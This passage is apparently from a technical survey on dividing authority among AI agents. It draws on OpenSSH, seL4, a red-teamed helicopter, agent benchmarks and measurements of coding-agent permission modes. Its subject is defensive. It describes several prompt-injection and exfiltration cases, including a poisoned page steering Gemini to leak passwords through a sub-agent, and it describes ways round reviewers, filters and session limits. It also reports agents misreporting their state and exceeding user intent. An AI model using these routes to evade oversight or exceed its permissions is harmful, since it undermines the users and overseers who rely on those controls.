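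A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set of abilities that becomes safe if any member is removed. An auditor can check whether a given set qualifies by running Spera's algorithm, which quickly computes everything a set of abilities leads to, on the full set and then again with each member left out in turn. Spera's claim that this problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast general method is likely to exist, therefore appears to be a mistake. Finding every minimal unsafe set can still be a large job, because there may be too many to list. If an outcome needs 20 ingredients and there are two separate ways to get each one, there are $2^{20}$, or more than a million, minimal unsafe sets.

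Checking separation of duty can also be hard. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri show that directly enforcing a policy that requires at least a certain number of users to cooperate to have all the permissions for a sensitive task is coNP-complete in general. When the minimum is two, an auditor can simply check that no single user holds every permission. With a higher minimum, the auditor may have to consider a very large number of groups of users.

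Muruaga also assumes that attackers can't corrupt the enforcement layer. The layer is much simpler than a language model, but every restriction depends on it, as with the central computer in the broadcast architecture. If it fails with probability 0.001, and its failure is enough to let the false bank claim through, the probability of paying that claim is at least 0.001, even if the probability that two independent units both make the mistake is only 0.0004. The layer must also check actions one at a time. If two agents try to read and send at the same moment, and the layer checks both actions against an empty history, it will allow both.

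An intact layer can still allow attacks if the permissions it enforces are too broad. In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built a similar system and varied only the permissions granted at the start of each task. With the minimum permissions, none of 45 attacks succeeded. When the starting permissions also included one external web address for convenience, 30 succeeded. They also point out that such a system controls only the actions that pass through it, so a plug-in with its own network connection would escape it.

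Another premise is that an attacker controls only one agent. Muruaga's theorems depend on this less than an ordinary two-party approval rule does, which fails once an attacker controls both parties. The session history covers all the agents, so a second compromised agent can't complete a forbidden pair within the same session. But the history resets with each new session. An attacker who controls an agent that saves notes could have it read a document today and send the contents tomorrow. When Muruaga tested an attack that split reading and sending between two sessions, the system allowed it.

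Some leaks remain possible even if every premise holds. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores the content and volume of messages can't prevent leaks through a permitted channel that outsiders can read, because it must treat a harmless message and one containing a secret the same way if both have the same sender, purpose, data label and destination. In their tests with a small language model, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked tasks to 9. All nine were in code review, where the agent's job included posting a comment that outsiders could see. In a separate test, a filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret text stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

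An agent can also cause harm using only the permissions it has. In experiments with agents on shared infrastructure, *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) found that enforcement removed the harm caused by agents exceeding the scope of their task, but agents could still misreport their own state while staying within that scope.

### Muruaga's tests on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated office, banking, travel and chat tools while attackers try to misdirect it. To test the enforcement layer separately from the model's judgement, Muruaga assumed the attacker already controlled the model. In 609 pairings of a user task with an attack, the test software inserted the attacker's tool call immediately after the agent's first legitimate one.

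With the enforcement layer, the success rate of attacks meant to send data or money out fell to zero, from between 75 and 100 per cent depending on the type of attack and the tools. The rate fell from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent for attacks meant to destroy something, and from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent for attacks meant to manipulate records, for example by adding a false calendar entry.

No attack succeeded in sending data out, which fits the theorem, because stealing data usually takes two steps and the layer can block the second. Manipulation may take only one step, which can look just like the user's own task. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded, 14 used a type of action that the task also needed. On InjecAgent, where many of the attacks that cause direct harm also need only one permitted action, 60.4 per cent still succeeded with the full list in place. Most of the reduction in destruction and manipulation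 on AgentDojo came from a different rule, which checks each action against a purpose declared at the start of the session.

The other four successful attacks, all in the office tools, deleted files because the list for those tools didn't forbid reading followed by deletion. Muruaga had given that list a perfect coverage score, but the score measures only whether the list covers the prohibited outcomes its author thought of, so it can't reveal any the author missed.

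The protection also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed. Over 949 combinations of tasks and attacks, the share fell by 13.9 percentage points when the layer refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person giving that approval. The effect varied widely. In banking, completion fell from 68.8 per cent to 50.0 without approvals and 58.8 with them, while in travel the agent did about as well with approvals as without the layer. A real approver would add delay and might approve an attack by mistake.

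These tests are better evidence for forbidden combinations than for dividing work among agents. AgentDojo runs a single agent, so the results don't compare a separated system with an end-to-end one. Muruaga also tested delegation in 99 constructed scenarios, with chains of two to eight steps, and the software made the expected decision in all of them. This shows that the software follows its rules, but not that a chain of real agents would finish its work. The inserted attacks didn't adapt to the defence, and Muruaga designed the separate set of adaptive attacks without an outside team.

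Muruaga also compared the system with Progent, an earlier tool that uses hand-written policies to restrict what an agent may do. Both stopped every attack in the comparison and completed similar shares of tasks, with Progent 1.6 points ahead on average. For a single agent, simpler restrictions on its tools therefore did as well as the full model of delegation.

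## The record of separation in operating systems, servers and aircraft

Programmers divided authority between programs long before AI agents existed. Engineers had both an undivided and a separated version of a widely used login server and of an uncrewed helicopter. The two versions of each did the same job, so they can be compared in a way that tests on a single agent don't allow.

### A login server in two parts

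OpenSSH is a program that lets people log in to a computer over the internet. Anyone can connect to it, so it has to read data before verifying who sent it. It also needs the powers of the superuser, the account on a Unix computer that can do anything, because it checks passwords, proves the server's identity with a secret key and opens sessions for whichever user logs in. In early versions, one process did all of this for each connection, so a mistake in the code that read network data could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

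*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes splitting the OpenSSH server process into a monitor, which keeps the superuser's powers, and a worker, which handles all network traffic and has almost no permissions. The worker runs under its own account, so it can't interfere with other programs, and the only part of the file system it can reach is an empty directory where it can't create files. For anything that needs special powers, it has to send the monitor a request.

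A login with a password goes roughly like this:

1. The worker asks the monitor to sign a digest of the opening exchange, which proves the server's identity. The monitor returns the signature and keeps the key.
2. The worker passes on the user name, and the monitor looks it up and reports whether it is valid.
3. The worker passes on the password, and the monitor answers yes or no.
4. After a yes, the worker exits and the monitor starts a new one, which has that user's permissions and no others.

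The monitor tracks the stage of the login and accepts only the requests allowed at that stage. Before login, the worker can request a signature only once. If the worker makes a request that isn't allowed, the monitor shuts down. An attacker who takes over the worker can therefore obtain a signature, which gives some authority over the key, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

Including outside libraries, 8,391 of about 26,000 lines of code, or 32 per cent, still ran with special privileges. The monitor accounts for only 900 of them. Provos and colleagues reason that if mistakes are spread evenly through the code, two thirds of them would no longer give an attacker those privileges. They call this a back-of-the-envelope analysis. A line count is a crude measure of danger, because a single mistake in the 803 lines that handle authentication, which are still privileged, could matter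 more than a hundred elsewhere.

The five known flaws that Provos and colleagues discuss are better evidence. Each had allowed attackers to become superuser. Attackers could exploit three without logging in: an arithmetic error in a function that processed network packets, a bug in one of the login methods, and an error in the compression library zlib. Other people maintain zlib, so no review of OpenSSH's own code would have found that error. To exploit the other two, an attacker had to be logged in already as an ordinary user.

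The split would have contained all five. A stranger who exploited one of the first three would have controlled a process with almost no permissions, and a logged-in user would have gained no new permissions. Some of the flaws were unknown when the designers built the split, so they can't have designed it around those flaws. But the designers chose the examples, and they discuss no flaw in the one-third of the code that stayed privileged.

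An attacker who controls the worker can still try to exhaust the machine's memory or processor time, or connect to nearby computers that trust the server because of its address. The attacker can also send malformed requests to the monitor in the hope of finding a bug, so Provos and colleagues recommend a careful audit of that interface.

To add privilege separation, the team changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, and a 10-megabyte transfer took 4.243 seconds instead of 4.229, both differences within the measurement error. Separation added little delay because the two processes never pass large amounts of data to each other. Handing a live session from the old worker to the new one after login was awkward because it meant exporting the old worker's entire state. OpenSSH's documentation later described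 privilege separation as mandatory.

### Critical flaws in the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and any code inside it can bypass the system's security. Linux keeps its file systems, network code and device drivers in the kernel, which had grown to about 26 million lines by 2018. A flaw in the driver for an obscure wireless device can therefore expose everything on the computer. A microkernel contains only the most basic functions, in roughly 10,000 lines, and the other services run as separate programs, each with its own limited permissions.

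Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, estimated how this split would have changed the effects of real flaws. They took all 115 Linux flaws in the public CVE catalogue as of late 2017 with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. For each one, they imagined an operating system that did everything Linux does but ran on seL4, a microkernel whose code has a machine-checked proof of correctness. They then assessed whether an attacker who exploited the flaw could read or alter the data of a bug-free application on that system, or stop it from working, if the application needed the network, file storage and the screen.

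They assumed the worst about each flaw, so if a catalogue entry mentioned that an attacker might be able to run code, they judged that the attacker could. Two of the three authors each judged every flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three entries contained too little information to judge, which left 112.

| Judgement | Flaws | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Removed by the split | 33 | 29% |
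| Removed only if the microkernel is also proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| Weakened to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Weakened, but some data still exposed or open to change | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

From these figures, Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96 per cent of the flaws would no longer be critical. That figure includes the 12 flaws that the proof removes. If an unproved microkernel had kept all 12, the figure would be 95 of 112, or 85 per cent. The largest group of flaws would still have let an attacker read or change something, but not take over the whole machine.

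One flaw in that wireless driver might have let an attacker run code inside the kernel by sending a crafted packet. In the split system, the attacker would control only the driver, which could communicate with the Wi-Fi service and little else. A flaw in a file system is harder to contain, because the file system has to handle everybody's files. Biggs and colleagues counted one such flaw as only a loss of service because they assumed that the application encrypts its files with a key the file system can't reach. They concede that most existing applications take no such precautions.

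Separation did not limit the damage that a flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver could cause. The driver had only the access its job required, which included a shared electrical connection called a bus. An attacker could use the bus to replace the software that runs before the kernel when the phone starts, and so gain control of the entire device.

These results rest on judgements about a system that nobody had built. Heiser is one of seL4's developers, so the study isn't disinterested. It counts existing flaws in Linux but can't count new ones that programmers would introduce in the messages between services, and it considers each flaw separately, though an attacker might combine two. Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, which doesn't cover any of these problems. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, acknowledges that three commercial microkernel systems,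 QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, have had critical flaws of their own. Even so, the direction of the result is hard to dispute, because in Linux a fault in almost any service is a fault in the kernel.

For a long time, the main objection to the design was that it was slow. A program that needs a service has to send a message to another program and wait for the answer, and the microkernels of the 1980s did this slowly enough to discredit the idea. Later microkernels cut the round trip to well under a microsecond. Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, roughly estimates the overhead for a busy machine with 61,000 requests a second. At two round trips per request and 1,000 processor cycles per round trip, it is 122 million cycles a second, or about 4 per cent of one 3 GHz core.

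The proof takes more work. According to the blog post *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), by one of the study's authors, verifying seL4 took about 12 person-years, and the effort grows with the square of the amount of code. Taken literally, that would mean some 80 million person-years for Linux. Removing the 12 flaws that only a proof would remove therefore also depends on the split, since without it the kernel would be far too large to prove correct.

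### A helicopter with a hostile camera

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested separation in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme by hiring a "red team" of professional hackers to attack the programme's vehicles. One vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Its flight computer flies the helicopter, and its mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs a camera.

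The original helicopter's mission software was a single 87,000-line application on Linux. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the red team broke in within an hour. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by members of the seL4 team, adds that the hackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

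Boeing's engineers rebuilt the mission computer in stages. They first moved the whole application onto seL4 without dividing it, which by itself added no security. Then they divided it into isolated partitions that could exchange only specified messages, and rewrote the most important parts in a safer programming language. The camera kept its ordinary copy of Linux, which everyone expected to have exploitable flaws.

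According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team spent six weeks trying to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. The programme then gave the team full control of the camera's partition, as if they had already broken into it. The team also had the source code and the design documents.

From there they could run anything inside the partition. They could also send false data to the mission manager, the program that determines what the helicopter does next, but the mission manager checked the camera's data before using it. They couldn't get into any other partition, alter the helicopter's route or reach the flight computer. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) dates the final demonstration, a flight with people on board, to 9 February 2017. During that flight, rogue camera software failed to change the route and push the helicopter into simulated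 restricted airspace.

A second attack in flight began with an infected USB device. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the virus entered through the data-logging program. In the old design, it could spread to the camera and make it fold itself away. The crew would then have had to abandon the mission, because the helicopter used the camera to guide itself around a target. In the new design, the logger and the camera had separate partitions, and the virus couldn't cross between them. An attacker who already held the camera's partition could presumably still fold the camera away and force the crew to abandon the mission, but the helicopter would keep flying safely.

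Comparing the old vehicles with the new ones doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separation. On the first test vehicle, a small quadcopter, the researchers also rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code and added checks on who was sending commands. The camera test is much more informative because the hackers already controlled everything in the partition, so the quality of the camera's software can't explain why they stayed there. The partition's boundary and the mission manager's checks on the data that crossed it kept them from getting out.

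seL4's proofs describe that boundary precisely. If a program's only permission outside itself is to send messages to another program, the most it can change elsewhere is the receiver's message buffer and whether the receiver is waiting or running. No later sequence of events can give it more access than that. The proofs stop at the message buffer, however. They don't cover what the receiver does after reading a false message.

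The security case has other limits. Cofer and colleagues assume that every command from an authorised user is legitimate, including one that would crash the aircraft, because a military operator may have a reason to give it. They accept that there is no straightforward way to stop an attacker who steals that user's identity, so a compromised ground station can still endanger the entire helicopter. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) similarly criticises current drones because their communication protocols do not account for misuse by an attacker or an unskilled pilot. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, also say that the programme assumed the hardware was correct. The accounts of the test come from the people who ran it or built the software, although the red team had good access and plenty of time.

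### Robots that hold each other back

Even when a boundary stops one unit from taking another's permissions, the second unit can still depend on the first. Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, studied this problem in a group of small robots that moved together towards an infrared beacon. No robot was in charge. The group's movement resulted from each robot following simple rules for avoiding its neighbours without losing contact with them.

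Such a swarm tolerated the total loss of power in one robot, as engineers often expect of a group with no leader to lose. The dead robot became an obstacle, and the others could move on without it. A failure of the motors alone was much worse, because the robot stood still while its electronics went on working. Its neighbours continued to treat it as a member of the group and tried to stay near it, which hindered the group's movement.

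Adding robots then makes the problem worse. If, for illustration, each robot had a 2 per cent chance of motor failure during a run, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 18 per cent for 10 robots and 87 per cent for 100. Bjerknes and Winfield combined trials with a reliability model and found that, with failures of this worst kind, reliability fell quickly as the swarm grew.

Every robot in the swarm has the same abilities, so the swarm isn't an example of capability separation, but it is relevant because units in separated systems also wait for one another. In the email example, the sender can detect that a crashed reader has stopped, but a reader that keeps returning summaries with half the messages missing could hold up the work for days. In OpenSSH, which faces a similar problem, the monitor ends the connection when the worker sends a request that makes no sense at that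 stage, rather than trying to continue with a partly broken worker.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Some separated systems depend on one unit to catch another's mistakes, as when a bank requires a second approval for a payment. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a version of this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). At the time, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams each write the same program and taking the majority result. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

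Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a hypothetical missile-defence system. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million test inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and different programmers made different mistakes on them.

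The result means that even units with different authors and different code risk failing from a common cause, and such failures can account for most of the chance that two units fail together. Checking one program against another still has some value, since the programs didn't all fail at once. The finding matters less for OpenSSH, where the monitor only checks whether a request is on a short list and doesn't repeat the worker's job.

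### From fixed programs to AI agents

The boundary itself is the part of this record that carries over most directly to AI agents. Unix and seL4 do not rely on the programs they confine to behave well, and the red team made its camera software as hostile as it could. The same kind of boundary can confine an email reader, however capable its language model is.

Judging the messages that cross the boundary is a harder problem. OpenSSH's monitor can accept or reject a request based on its type and the stage of the login, without any information about the person at the other end. An agent that receives the sentence "the customer has waited three weeks, so refund her in full" has to judge whether the claim is true and the request is reasonable. Even if the sentence arrives over a perfectly secure channel, an attacker could have written it. Standard replies, as in the email example, would let agents'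 messages be checked more like OpenSSH's requests, but only for jobs that standard replies can handle.

Separation may also slow AI agents more than it slowed OpenSSH. OpenSSH lost almost no speed because its two parts exchanged only short messages, but when an agent hands over a long document, or a summary of one, another language model has to read it.

A login also involves the same few steps every time, while agents' tasks vary, so agents usually hold permissions that the current task doesn't need. These extra permissions matter more for an agent than for an ordinary program. OpenSSH's worker has no reason to connect to nearby computers unless an attacker has taken it over. An AI agent may look for another route when the permitted one is blocked, so it could use a forgotten connection like the touchscreen's bus even without an attack.

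Knight and Leveson's result is a reason not to rely on a second agent to catch such behaviour, particularly one that runs on the same language model. A small conventional program is safer when it can check requests against a short list of permitted ones, as OpenSSH does, because persuasive wording has no effect on it.

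## Measurements of how authority is divided in deployed coding agents

A coding agent writes and tests software on a programmer's computer and usually has a tool that runs any command. OpenSSH's designers could draw up a short list of permitted requests for a login, but nobody can do that for an agent with such a tool. Coding agents instead combine permission modes, user approval, sometimes a second language model that reviews commands, and sometimes a sandbox that limits what a running command can reach.

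Determining whether a control separates authority in a coding agent system requires checking every route to an outcome and counting the parties each route needs. The number of agents isn't enough to show separation, because the extra agents may have the same authority as the first. Permission settings can also mislead, because a setting often governs only one tool, as the file-editing block in OpenCode's Plan mode does.

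### From outcomes to scores

Chen and colleagues measured how authority is divided in OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode, using August 2026 versions in 13 configurations. They began with a list of 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of passwords, deleting a folder outside the project or changing who has access to a service. Each outcome is defined by its result, regardless of which tool produces it. For example, a deployment counts only if the running application changes, and replacing a password counts only if the new one works and the old one doesn't.

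For each outcome, they then looked for the minimal groups of parties able to bring it about. A party is a person or a language model that acts or gives a binding approval. A sandbox is part of the configuration, not a party. A group is minimal if removing any member would leave it unable to produce the outcome. In the earlier bank example, the minimal group is the case handler alone if the handler can pay directly, and the handler and the reviewer together if both must act.

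The team carried out the operations in test environments and read the products' source code to rule out smaller groups. Where an action needed approval, the test supplied it, so the results show whose consent is needed for an outcome but not how readily they would give it.

Three scores summarise the groups. Let $X$ be the full list of outcomes, $X_C$ the outcomes that configuration $C$ makes possible, and $m_C(x)$ the size of the smallest group that can cause outcome $x$. System authority, $v_C$, is the share of the list that the configuration can reach, and authority separation, $\bar m_C$, is the average number of parties needed for the outcomes within reach:

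$$v_C = \frac{|X_C|}{|X|}, \qquad \bar m_C = \frac{1}{|X_C|}\sum_{x \in X_C} m_C(x).$$

The third score measures one party's authority. If $d_C(p,x)$ is the size of the smallest minimal group for $x$ that includes party $p$, then

$$a_C(p) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\frac{1}{d_C(p,x)}.$$

A party scores 1 for an outcome it can cause alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it belongs to no minimal group.

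In Codex's Ask mode, the assistant can cause 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user's approval, while two are out of reach. System authority is therefore $597/599 = 0.997$, and authority separation is $(318 + 2 \times 279)/597 = 1.467$. The assistant's own authority is

$$\frac{318 + 279/2}{599} = 0.764,$$

and the user's is $(279/2)/599 = 0.233$.

These scores aren't shares of a fixed total. If authority is replicated, so that a second assistant can do everything the first can, the second gets the same score and the first one's score doesn't change. Separating authority lowers the score. If a reviewer's approval becomes necessary for an outcome that the assistant used to cause alone, the assistant's credit for that outcome falls from 1 to 1/2.

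### Approvals, filters and sandboxes

The counts from Chen and colleagues cover three Codex modes, two OpenCode modes and four Gemini modes. They include each Gemini mode both with and without a model reviewer.

| Configuration | Outcomes within reach | Need one party | Need two | Need three | Authority separation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex Ask or Auto | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
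| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build or Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
| Gemini Default with reviewer | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Auto-edit with reviewer | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.672 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Yolo with reviewer | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
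| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |
| Gemini Plan with reviewer | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.947 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to those the system can cause, both of which involve changing the user's identity or password in a session that is already open. Its larger effect is to raise the share of outcomes on the list that the assistant can cause end to end, without anyone else, from 53 per cent to 100.

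Some of Codex's controls protect better than others. One is a filter that recognises forced-deletion commands. It sends them to the user in Ask mode and to a model reviewer in Auto mode, and rejects them in Full Access mode. In tests, the filter missed other ways of writing the same command, so in all three modes Codex could delete files inside the workspace, the folder it is working on, without approval. Outside the workspace, Ask and Auto still required approval from the user or the reviewer, because the sandbox blocked the deletion itself.

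OpenCode has a similar filter for files outside the project but no sandbox behind it, so the assistant could delete those files on its own. The team reported these weaknesses privately to OpenAI and OpenCode in September 2026, but doesn't claim that either has confirmed them. The comparison is consistent with the record of older systems, where limiting what a program can reach has been more reliable than judging what its requests mean.

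Some apparent separation also comes from the way a program happens to do a job. Installing a software package may trigger a review because the usual tool writes to a temporary folder outside the workspace. If another method avoids that folder, the assistant can install the package without review, so the review requirement never prevented it from installing the package on its own.

In Codex's Auto mode, the model reviewer could cause 134 outcomes by itself. Its permissions are labelled read-only, but that restriction applies to files. Of the 134 outcomes, 104 were reads, but others changed something. In one, the reviewer cancelled unfinished changes to a database through a connection that was already open. The reviewer is a replicated holder of authority for these 134 outcomes and a necessary second party for 279 others, which gives it a score of $(134 + 279/2)/599 = 0.457$.

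Gemini's reviewer comes closer to pure separation. Turning it on makes the reviewer necessary for every outcome except 11 that finish before the review stage, and adds nothing to what the system can do. In Yolo mode, which requires user confirmation in only seven cases, turning on the reviewer lowers the assistant's authority from 0.916 to 0.468. In Default mode with the reviewer on, 473 outcomes need the assistant, the reviewer and the user.

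Gemini's Plan mode instead removes the command line. This reduces the outcomes Gemini can reach by 86 per cent, from 552 to 76, most of which are reads. An agent without a command line can't run tests, so the restriction suits planning better than programming. OpenCode's Plan mode keeps the command line and reaches the same 537 outcomes as its Build mode, each through a single party.

No outcome in the 13 configurations needed two agents that each did part of the work. Any extra party an outcome needed was a reviewer, or a user who approved the action or supplied input. If these products divide authority at all, they therefore use separation of duty rather than the division between reader and sender in the email example.

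### Sub-agents that inherit authority

All three products let the main agent hand work to sub-agents. In Codex, the sub-agents that the team examined inherit the main agent's permissions and approval settings, so each has the same score as the main agent, 0.764 in Ask and Auto and 1.000 in Full Access. If a main agent in Full Access starts nine sub-agents, each of the ten agents can cause all 599 outcomes alone, which is pure authority replication.

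OpenCode's sub-agents have different names and tools, but every type that can run commands scores 0.896, the same as the main agent. One of these is Explore, which is meant for looking through a project's code. The main agent must ask the user before it opens a project's secret settings file with its ordinary file-reading tool, but Explore may read the same file without asking. Delegation can therefore remove the need for the user's approval, as well as give another agent the same authority.

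Some of Gemini's sub-agents have less authority than the main assistant. The Generalist has the same authority, but the Investigator can only read and search, and can cause 69 outcomes alone without the model reviewer. A third sub-agent, which answers questions about Gemini, can cause none. The Investigator is much like the email reader, except that adding it removes no permissions from the main assistant. An attacker who takes over the Investigator with a hidden instruction gains little directly, but one who takes over the main assistant gains as much as if the Investigator didn't exist.

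Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a problem with reviewing the actions of sub-agents in its coding agent, Claude Code. A sub-agent receives its task from the main agent where a user's message would normally be, so a reviewer that sees only the sub-agent's session may conclude that the user authorised a task the main agent invented. Claude Code's model reviewer therefore checks the task before the handover, when it can still block it, and checks the sub-agent's actions again before the result goes back. If it finds a problem in this second check, it adds a warning but still delivers the result.

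### Harm, frequency and inattentive reviewers

All 599 outcomes have equal weight in the scores, whatever harm they could do, so reversing the letters in a line of text counts as much as deleting a folder outside the project. Equal weighting could make a sensible design look poorly separated. If the 279 outcomes that need approval in Codex's Ask mode had ten times the weight of the others, authority separation would rise from 1.467 to about 1.90. If the harmful outcomes were mainly among the 318 that the assistant can cause alone, the average would make the design look better separated than it is.

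The scores also describe what is possible, not how often it happens, and experiments are needed to show whether separation stops attacks. A configuration does not protect users who turn it off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users had also written their own rules for running commands without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

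Another problem is that a reviewer counts as one party no matter how easily it is persuaded. Codex's Ask and Auto modes have the same authority separation, although a person approves actions in one and a language model in the other. Evidence from Claude Code, where users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, suggests that this difference can matter a great deal. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are probably for harmless commands.

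Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in the approval prompt. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6 per cent), while the model reviewer blocked the same commands 937 times (89 per cent). Testers who had already answered at least 50 prompts refused only about 5 per cent. With approvers like these, an action that formally needs both the assistant and a human would go ahead almost as often as one that needs only the assistant.

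The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than programmers who were. Anthropic also sells the product and was explaining why it had made the model reviewer the default. Its earlier results were less favourable to the model. The reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic concedes that switching to the model could be a step backwards for somebody who reads every prompt carefully.

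If Chen and colleagues overlooked a way to cause an outcome, the system's true reach can only be greater than they report, and the number of parties needed for that outcome can only be smaller. They also tested particular settings, with Gemini's optional sandbox left off, so a user who switches it on may have a more restricted agent.

The scores also do not show whether a job needs the authority an agent has. *Aletheia* (2026) tests this for the permissions requested in a coding project's written instructions to agents. It runs the task once with all of those permissions and again with individual ones removed, to see whether the agent still finishes. A permission that makes no difference is a candidate for removal under least privilege.

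### Flaws in the software around the model

An agent also includes ordinary code, called the runtime, that connects the language model to the computer and can have flaws of its own. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the runtime of OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can use the command line, files, browser, stored passwords and messaging apps on its owner's computer. The runtime assembles the model's prompt, interprets its output, loads add-ons, checks permissions and carries out actions.

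Every part of the runtime has all of the agent's privileges, so no internal boundary would contain a fault in one part. A mistake in the part that loads add-ons, for example, could expose the owner's passwords even if the language model had refused every suspicious request. OpenSSH had the same weakness before its designers split it into parts with different privileges.

Zhang and colleagues describe such agents as lacking a boundary, but they didn't test this by breaking into one part and seeing how far they got. They instead collected 446 flaws that OpenClaw's developers had disclosed between late January and mid-May 2026, of which 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. Most of the flaws therefore didn't amount to an easy takeover of the whole computer, although severity scores also reflect how hard a flaw is to exploit.

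The team then tested whether two code-scanning programs could find such flaws. On 217 flaws that the team hadn't used to write its new rules, the scanners found 21.7 and 13.8 per cent with their standard rules, and 66.8 and 75.1 per cent with the new ones. The test was lenient because it counted any warning in a file that the developers later repaired as a success. On OpenClaw's current code, the new rules produced thousands of warnings, and only six of the 50 that a reviewer checked were correct. Scanning at this level can't replace a boundary, which limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found. The study covers only OpenClaw, and the team's expectation that other local agents have similar weaknesses is untested.

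OpenClaw is divided into modules, but this doesn't contain the damage from a malicious one. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) describes a small core surrounded by plug-ins from other developers, with a partly ambiguous boundary between what is trusted and what isn't. OpenClaw loads plug-ins without strictly checking them for tampering, so a malicious plug-in can expand limited local access into much broader control. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) recommends limiting what each session, tool and extension can reach, and withholding passwords from the agent until a task needs them. A compromised extension could then still misuse whatever its task required, but it could no longer collect every password on the computer.

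## Experiments that split the reading of untrusted material from the power to act

None of the coding agents that Chen and colleagues measured divides a job between one agent that reads and another that acts. Researchers have built systems that do, to test whether the division stops attacks. Most designs follow a rule about which abilities one agent may combine.

### Three abilities that no agent should combine

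*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may have written, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The single email assistant in the earlier example has all three. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that language models can't reliably tell whose instructions they're reading, because everything reaches them as one sequence of text. Like Christodorescu and colleagues, he distrusts safeguards that catch most attacks but not all.

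Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may be able to do at most two of three things: process untrustworthy input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. The third is broader than Willison's equivalent because it also covers attacks that steal nothing, such as making an agent delete a mailbox.

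An email assistant can comply in three ways. It can read mail only from trusted senders, work without any private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Each option limits what the assistant can do. An assistant that answers strangers from a private mailbox needs all three properties, and Meta then requires human approval or some other reliable check. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, so approval may add little. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also notes that an agent that needs approval to send has still read sensitive records, which could leak by another permitted route.

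The rule covers only the worst effects of prompt injection. Meta excludes the agent's own mistakes, so an assistant that follows the rule can still send a customer the wrong date.

A single agent can also comply by losing a permission partway through its work, which separates the abilities in time rather than between agents. For example, it might browse the internet first and then permanently give up outside communication before it opens any internal system.

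Applying the rule to two agents separately can be misleading. In the email example, the reader has the untrusted mail and the private data, while the sender has the outside channel, so both seem to comply. But a free-text summary can carry both the stranger's instructions and the private data to the sender. Willison reports that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated such a failure in Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A poisoned web page led the Gemini model to collect passwords and code, which then left through a browser sub-agent. The sub-agent gave no protection because Gemini could direct it to the attacker's site.

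### One email agent against two

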